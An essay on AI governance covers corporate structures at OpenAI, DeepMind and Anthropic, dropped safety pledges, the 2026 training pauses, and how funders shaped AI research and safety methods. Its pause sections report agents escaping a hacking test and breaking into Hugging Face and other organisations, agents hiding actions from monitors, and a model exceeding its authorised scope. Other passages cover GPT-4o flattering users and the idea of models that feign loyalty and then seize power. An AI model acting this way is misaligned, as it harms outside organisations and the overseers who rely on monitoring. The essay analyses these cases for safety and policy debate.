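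Other recommendations would apply however many projects there were. Developers would train AI to refuse requests to help with a coup or insert hidden loyalties, outside groups would audit models and their training data, and security would be strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. The court that counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic has made it harder to maintain refusals as a protection.

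All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. It also assumes the systems do what the plotters want. Systems that only pretended to be loyal might help with a coup and then take power for themselves.

Having several AI companies isn't enough to prevent concentrated power if they all become part of the same state. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but disastrous future in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to promote growth and compete with other countries. The companies buy up much of the economy and, because of security concerns, become partners of the state. They could then damage a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that the powerful would stop serving people they no longer needed, and regards competition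 policy as one of the main defences.

Even a country that rejects centralisation could also end up with one dominant project if there is a fast takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky expects. Davidson and Hadshar suggest making the leading company sell cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective computing power used for its best one. Such a rule would keep rivals close behind, but it would also give thieves more copies to steal, and a government would have to enforce it against what might by then be the most powerful company in the country.

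## Whether founding aims survive money and competition

People who argue about who should build advanced AI usually assume that a careful builder will stay careful. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said that they put safety ahead of profit, but the record since then is mixed. Each organisation has given up, or failed to obtain, an arrangement that would have protected that priority. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped work that they could have continued.

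### How an institution drifts

A laboratory that wants to influence frontier AI by building it must order computing power long before it knows what its models will earn. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases when it filed for its stock market listing in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

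Commitments like these make caution expensive. A laboratory that pays $40 billion a year for hardware pays about $770 million for each week the hardware stands idle. A pause in training costs less, because the laboratory can usually switch the machines to other work. The same delay would cost a small institute with few bills very little.

Investors can also set conditions. In 2025 the Japanese firm SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The investment could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Investors who own shares also have legal claims, which the directors of a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI or Anthropic must balance against its public purpose. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, and not the people the company is supposed to benefit, can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong.

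Staff can change an institution by leaving it, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 employees would object to a risky release. Each year a third of the objectors resign in frustration, and a tenth of the other staff leave. If the new recruits have the same mix of views as the people who stayed, only 15% of the staff would object after three years.

Competition makes it easy for a laboratory's leaders to justify each precaution they drop. They can sincerely believe that dropping it serves the original aim, because a laboratory that falls behind loses its influence.

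### OpenAI: from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI first.

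In 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit created a company in which investors could earn a limited profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which was what its founders were worried about. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the company, and in November 2023 it used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the employees who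 wanted him back.

OpenAI then planned to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and became a public benefit corporation on 28 October. Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The new structure has no profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the shares and has unusual powers, which OpenAI set out in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

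| Body | Powers since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Foundation's board | Appoints all the company's directors and can remove them; must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission |
| Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Company's board | Runs the business, but may consider only the mission when it decides on safety and security |
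| California Attorney General | Gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission |
| Outside investors | Receive profits, but can't appoint directors |

On paper, these safety powers are stronger than those at most companies. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because nobody had ever seen it impose its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, gave some evidence against that view in 2026, when he testified that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and that nobody had resisted.

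Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony but finds several weaknesses. The committee consists of part-time board members, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. In September, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Altman is one of these directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

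The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve on the foundation's board but not the company's. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, announced that he was joining the foundation's board and its safety committee. His appointment meets the condition if he stays off the company's board. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

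Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, asked a court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award more than $130 billion in damages. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to reject his claims, and the judge dismissed them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors found only that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

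### DeepMind: independence refused

DeepMind's founders tried to protect their aims before selling the London laboratory to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They obtained an ethics board and a promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes. Google never published the names of the board's members.

The founders later spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. It had been paying for DeepMind's heavy losses and had written off £1.1 billion of its debt in 2019, so it had little reason to let the laboratory go. In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

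In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and one of the founders who had sought the 2014 promise, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. Investors had not replaced him with someone less scrupulous, so either the competition had changed his mind or he no longer thought he could win the argument.

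DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse Google's offer. Anthropic's founders were starting their own company, so they could write protections into the terms of its shares.

### Anthropic: a trust and a broken pledge

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They later created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the papers for Anthropic's November 2026 listing describe five classes of shares.

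| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | The seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters | None |
| N | Business partners | Generally none | Yes |

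The founders also hold class A shares, so they do profit from the company. Each founder has one vote on how to use the class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters.

The trust's control over the board may be less secure than it looks. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust chooses three of the seven directors outright and nominates a fourth, who needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, will sit on that committee. The trust's majority could therefore depend on a director who needs the founders' approval. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The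 trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can replace directors who refuse to do so.

These arrangements protect Anthropic from its investors much better than from its founders. Anthropic has warned shareholders that it may delay or give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, which makes it harder for them to complain later. It may need their patience, since the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market. Mowshowitz thinks its finances are healthier, with $131 billion in hand before the listing and positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

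None of this protected Anthropic's best-known safety promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks instead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping while others raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

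His argument is reasonable for one laboratory, but it fails if every laboratory adopts it. Leads are now so short that if each laboratory will pause only when it is three months ahead, none will pause, however dangerous their models become.

Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It had given up one commitment but kept another despite serious consequences. This may be because the refusal directly prevented a use of Claude that Anthropic objected to, while a pause would have left its competitors free to build the same dangerous capabilities.

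### What the pauses of 2026 cost

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks, announced 18 August; the largest run waited until 28 August | Delayed research, extra security and monitoring |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, until 1 October | Lost research time and repairs |
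| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | OpenAI was still citing it as held back on 18 November | A missed October release |
| Anthropic's external hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Delayed tests and training |

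Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The August pause followed an attack in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model either (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It slowed Astra's development, as required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

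Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the slowdown caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, an expense that continues after the pause.

But OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that halting them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It realised its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement. By then OpenAI had strong legal and commercial reasons to stop, regardless of its mission.

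In the framework, OpenAI had also promised to specify safeguards for critical models before it had such a model. It had not done so when it classed Astra as critical, so it had to design the protections in a hurry. OpenAI did slow down as promised, but earlier preparation might have made the slowdown shorter.

In September OpenAI acted much faster, pausing training for 11 days after an incident that it says it contained. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately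 found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had hurt any customer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. Still, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too. OpenAI released another flagship in mid-November, so it went only weeks without a new one.

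The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half of the seven weeks for which a model typically leads Epoch AI's index. Losing that much time is a real sacrifice in a close race, but both companies kept selling their existing models and neither lost its place among the leaders. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter but was still 45%, and Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on unpopular models, strong competition and perhaps the season, not on its pause. These cases show that companies can stop for a few weeks to repair something, but nobody has yet tested whether one would stop for a year because it didn't know how to make a model safe.

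### Slowing down together

EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman called for industry-wide safety standards when he announced the August pause. On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each laboratory, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

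Anthropic promised to take only the first of these steps on its own. As Mowshowitz reads its listing documents, the company confirms that the other steps must apply to the whole industry, and says it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company can sincerely want a general slowdown while planning to win if there isn't one, but investors have paid for the plan to win.

Altman had promised to match Anthropic by giving evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project but argues that it falls short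 of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the project as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

Political spending is another way to judge such calls. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group has spent millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the donation was personal, and the New York Times reported that the couple withdrew a pledge to give another $25 million.

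### Research bodies and states under the same pressure

Competition also tests institutions that have no shareholders. American government agencies and Britain's Wellcome Trust paid for most of the Human Genome Project, which published the DNA sequences it read, normally within 24 hours. In May 1998 the founders of a new company, Celera, announced that they would read the whole genome in three years, well before the public project's target of 2005. Celera planned to sell access to its data.

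The public scientists kept publishing their data every day, but they changed their schedule, releasing a rough draft in 2000 and finishing the accurate version in 2003. Competition made them hurry and accept a less careful first result, but they kept their main aim. They could do so because their funders wanted the data to be public, and Wellcome increased its support within days of Celera's announcement. Publishing also did little to slow them down, whereas AI safety is harder to preserve in a race because precautions take time.

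India's nuclear programme lost its declared peaceful aim without any pressure from investors. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, promoted nuclear power for development and campaigned for disarmament. Canada supplied a research reactor under a 1956 agreement that limited it to peaceful purposes. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Nehru's successor approved research on nuclear explosives, officially for peaceful work such as excavation. India exploded a device in 1974, using plutonium from the Canadian reactor, and openly tested weapons in 1998. The original aim may never have been wholly peaceful, since the scientist who led the programme wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. A state can also keep pursuing a purpose after its justification has gone, as the United States did when it continued the Manhattan Project after Germany had ceased to be a nuclear threat.

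### Telling the causes apart

If the corporate form causes a company to drift from its founding aims, it should do so even when no rival is close, and a public laboratory with close rivals should keep to its own aims. If competition is the cause, a company with a comfortable lead should become more careful, and public laboratories should drift as much as companies that face the same rivals.

OpenAI led its competitors for almost a year after it released GPT-4. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. This is only weak evidence against the corporate form, because OpenAI didn't know how long its lead would last, and universities and ministries also break promises about budgets.

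The removal of the profit cap is a clearer sign of the corporate form's influence. The cap only limited what investors could earn; it didn't slow OpenAI's research or directly help its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the Musk trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, but what it needed for that was money. A public laboratory that got the same sum from a government would have had no cap to remove. It might have had to accept military aims in return, so public funding could also lead a laboratory away from its founding aims.

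Anthropic's dropped pledge looks more like the effect of competition. The new policy depends explicitly on the company's position relative to its rivals, and a government laboratory in the same position could make the same argument about China. Neither competition nor pressure from investors explains well why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, since it had investors and a competitor was ready to take the work. Its founders' voting power may have helped it refuse, which suggests that an institution's behavior depends on who controls it as well as on whether it is a company.

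A binding rule that made every laboratory pause under the same conditions would best test whether competition or the corporate form is the main problem. If it is competition, we should expect companies to welcome the rule and restore the promises they dropped, because caution would no longer make them fall behind competitors. If it is the corporate form, we should expect them to keep lobbying for exemptions that benefit their shareholders. An American law alone wouldn't clearly separate the two explanations, because companies could still point to Chinese laboratories as a reason to hurry.

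## Whether funders have shaped the technology itself

Money and competition changed what AI companies promised, but they may not have changed the technology much. Nearly every leading system today is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are adjusted automatically during training. If researchers would have developed such networks under any funder, then funders have affected only who owns the systems and what the owners use them for. But if funders steered researchers towards neural networks, frontier AI paid for by armies or universities might have had different strengths and faults.

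The US Navy's role in reactor design shows that one sponsor's needs can determine the form a technology takes. AI has had several sponsors, one after another, so we can compare what each wanted with what lasted.

### Soldiers, ministries and gamers

The Defense Department was the main sponsor of early American AI. In 1961 its research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), started a computing programme with $5.8 million and a large computer the Air Force no longer needed. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who took charge the next year, wanted computers that people could work with directly, in command posts and elsewhere. He gave universities large grants and let them choose most of their own problems. Two of the programme's most lasting results, computers that many people could use at once and the network that grew into the internet, weren't AI.

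Federal funding makes it hard to treat American universities as a route separate from government. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the federal government had supplied the vast majority of their research funds in computing. DARPA (2018) credits itself with shaping AI based on hand-written rules, starting in the 1960s, and with helping to bring in machine learning, starting in the 1990s. The agency has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the same sponsor backed both main rival approaches, so its preferences can't explain why one beat the other.

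Japan's government supported a narrower line of research. In 1982 its trade ministry and the country's computer makers began the Fifth Generation project to help Japan lead the industry instead of following IBM. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer deduces answers from them, and they built special machines to run it. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker notes that these machines were poorly suited to neural networks. The project ended after ten years and roughly $400 million in spending. By then ordinary computers were fast enough that few customers wanted special ones, and the ministry gave the software away. The project trained researchers and produced some useful work on parallel computing, but it did not create a new industry.

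The United States had responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Defense Department spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. A 1983 document for Congress, which Gizmodo quotes, described future autonomous vehicles that could carry out reconnaissance and attack missions on land, at sea and in the air. DARPA organised the work around a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

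These applications influenced the underlying research. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA set many technical targets to suit them, such as understanding speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place. A company selling dictation software would care mostly about the first target, but a pilot needs the second. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) records that the vehicle had to drive off-road and carry all its computers on board.

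DARPA could choose the problems but couldn't make researchers solve them on schedule. Time reported that the $900,000 prototype confused shadows with logs and got mixed up at intersections. In 1987 Jack Schwarz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut the AI budget deeply because he didn't think AI was the next big wave.

Some of the work still proved useful. A logistics planner introduced in 1991 had saved the department as much by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. The driving research laid much of the groundwork for civilian driverless cars. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network to steer a test van, although the initiative's planners had expected more from rules and symbols.

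DARPA also paid for highly parallel computers, which do many calculations at once. The maker of one, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after the agency's initial funding ran out. Hooker argues that such machines needed a consumer market, and video games eventually provided one. Players wanted smoother, more detailed pictures and bought new graphics chips (GPUs) year after year. A GPU draws a picture by doing the same simple calculation for millions of points. It can do many of these calculations at once because none depends on the others.

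Training a neural network involves similar work. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications and gives a million answers, each of which can be calculated independently. A GPU does this much faster than an ordinary processor. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs. Chips made for gamers had given AI researchers a cheap machine, which neither DARPA nor Japan's trade ministry had managed to do.

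### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls this a hardware lottery. An idea wins if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades, partly because researchers didn't have the chips, even though by 1989 they had most of the methods they needed, including backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's numbers. Software was also an obstacle. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that handle logical statements well but are awkward for neural networks.

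Neural networks' lead now tends to reinforce itself, as in Arthur's model. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that customers already use. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design intended to recognise objects better from unfamiliar angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised AI chips.

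Hardware also influenced the transformer, the usual design for language models. Earlier language models usually read a text one word at a time. During training, a transformer can process all the words at once, which makes much better use of a GPU. Its inventors presented this as one of its main advantages.

It is less clear that the lottery is holding back anything better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then revises it over several rounds. But in 2025 Google and the start-up Inception both demonstrated text diffusion models that ran very quickly on existing chips. Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would give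 manufacturers a reason to make them.

Hooker admits it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her history is good evidence that unsuitable chips can delay a good idea for decades, but her main example, neural networks, eventually succeeded.

### Company money and narrower research

If company money has steered AI, the research that companies publish should be narrower than everyone else's. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They downloaded 1.84 million papers and used subject labels and vocabulary to pick out those about AI. They then used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, to identify more than 550 usable topics.

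They measured diversity by how evenly the papers cover the topics, by how different the topics are from one another, and by a combination of the two. If 99% of papers were about language models and the rest covered a hundred unrelated subjects, the field would look narrow on the first measure and diverse on the second.

On the first and third measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012 but stopped growing from 2017. In random samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on areas such as language, computer vision, online recommendations and advertising, while universities did more work on health and ethics.

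The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared the range of topics that 188 of them researched from 2018 to 2020, allowing for how much each had published. The gap between companies and other organisations was more than twice its standard error (a common test for ruling out chance) in only five of the 18 versions of the comparison. In all five, companies had the narrower range. But some of the narrowest organisations were elite universities, including MIT and Stanford. Companies may have influenced these universities, which often work with them, or the universities may have chosen the topics they found most promising.

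Company papers also had more influence, averaging 26 citations compared with 14 for other papers. They still received about twice as many after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic and year. The study can't show that companies caused the narrowing. A method can also grow while its share of papers shrinks. If its share falls from 10% to 2% while the field grows tenfold, researchers are writing twice as many papers about it.

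A 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far companies had come to dominate the field. Eastwood summarises it in *Study*.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
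| Leading benchmark results that involved a company | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. Ahmed worries that academics will follow the benchmarks that companies set, much as speech researchers once worked towards DARPA's targets. Thompson adds that industry's strength in research brings cheaper and better products. Companies have also helped academics directly by developing PyTorch (Meta) and TensorFlow (Google), free programming tools that many universities use.

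Companies still build nearly all the notable models, but Stanford HAI found that academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, while industry produced 11.5%, slightly less than government institutions. Industry produced 19 of the year's 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. It is more likely that companies now publish less of what they know than that they have lost influence over research. Academics can still study other kinds of AI, but they can rarely afford to build a version large enough to compete.

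### What customers did to safety methods

Training AI on human judgements, one of the most widely used safety methods, began as research without a product in mind. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. For example, it is hard to define a good backflip but easy to say which of two attempts looks better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements.

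Developers train language models in much the same way. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a person prefers A is, by the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

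This training proved very good for business. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

On the favourable view, customers paid for a safety method that trains models with human feedback. A model without this training mostly continues whatever text it receives, and may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. The training made models more helpful and better at refusing dangerous requests, so companies adopted it without waiting for a regulator to require it, and competition spread it to other laboratories. Millions of users then found faults that a small research team would have missed.

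Critics reply that the method rewards answers people like, and those answers may not be true or safe. Customers notice when a chatbot is rude, but they can't tell whether a polite one would try to avoid being shut down. Companies might therefore spend heavily on safety methods that improve the product and neglect those that address dangers customers never see.

The critics have a good example from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them excessively. OpenAI later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had probably weakened the part of the signal that limited flattery. Some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but trial users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Complaints followed, and the commercial embarrassment helped push the company to begin withdrawing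 the update within days.

Milder flattery may not embarrass anyone, and competition won't correct it if customers prefer it. In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

Commercial work has also produced a safety method by accident. Companies developed models that write out their reasoning before answering, mainly because such models solve harder problems in mathematics and programming. Developers can read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned that developers might lose this ability. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers instead of words might be more efficient, and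 a company under pressure to cut costs could adopt that design even though nobody could read the reasoning.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI accepted costly new monitoring that customers hadn't asked for, but only after the Hugging Face attack. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude shows that some buyers will punish a developer whose safety method limits what buyers can do.

Commercial use probably helped human feedback spread much faster than public research funding would have. Nobody knows which other safety methods it displaced, because there is no comparable laboratory without customers.

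### The case that neural networks simply worked

Sponsors would matter much less if neural networks won on merit. The best evidence that they did is the order of events. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a network trained on two gaming graphics cards in an image-recognition contest that academics had created. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Google bought their start-up the following year, so the breakthrough attracted company money more than it depended on it. A Canadian research institute, CIFAR, had supported such work since 2004, when few other funders were interested.

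Sponsors with very different aims have since chosen the transformer, the design behind the leading American and Chinese systems. Abu Dhabi's government paid for the Falcon models, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025. The Pentagon, which wanted purpose-built AI in 1983, now buys versions of the language models that companies sell to other customers.

Differences in funding haven't produced very different performance either. Quartz reported that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 percentage points ahead of its closest Chinese competitor in March 2026. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese government funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into the country's AI firms since 2000.

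This convergence would be stronger evidence if the laboratories had worked independently, but they read the same papers, copy one another's methods and use chips that are good at the same calculations. If a hardware lottery had favoured transformers in one country, these links could have spread them to all the others. A government that fears falling behind also has good reason to copy the leader's design rather than risk a new one.

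Sponsors still influence the finished systems. The Swiss universities published Apertus's training data and code, while most companies keep theirs secret. Chinese developers train their public chatbots to refuse politically sensitive questions because the state requires it. On present evidence, a sponsor has more influence over a model's data, openness and refusals than over its basic design. That influence is considerable, since two models with the same transformer design can behave very differently.

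To test the two explanations fairly, researchers would have to give a rival design its own chips and software and several years of generous funding, then compare how quickly each design improved as they spent more on it. If the rival still fell further behind, that would support the view that neural networks won on merit. If it caught up, the hardware lottery would look much more important. A state with unusual needs could provide similar evidence unintentionally. Suppose an army wanted AI that ran on very little power and whose decisions engineers could check line by line, and spent ten years developing it on its own chips. If its engineers still ended up with large neural networks, it would be hard to argue that commercial sponsors had chosen the design.

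The effect of customers on safety methods would be easier to test. A laboratory could train two copies of a model identically, except that one would also learn from users' ratings, and then ask outside experts to check both for flattery, deception and other faults. If the copy trained on ratings sold better but showed more of these faults, commercial use would be distorting the method. If it showed no more faults than the other copy, critics would need to find another cause for the flattery.
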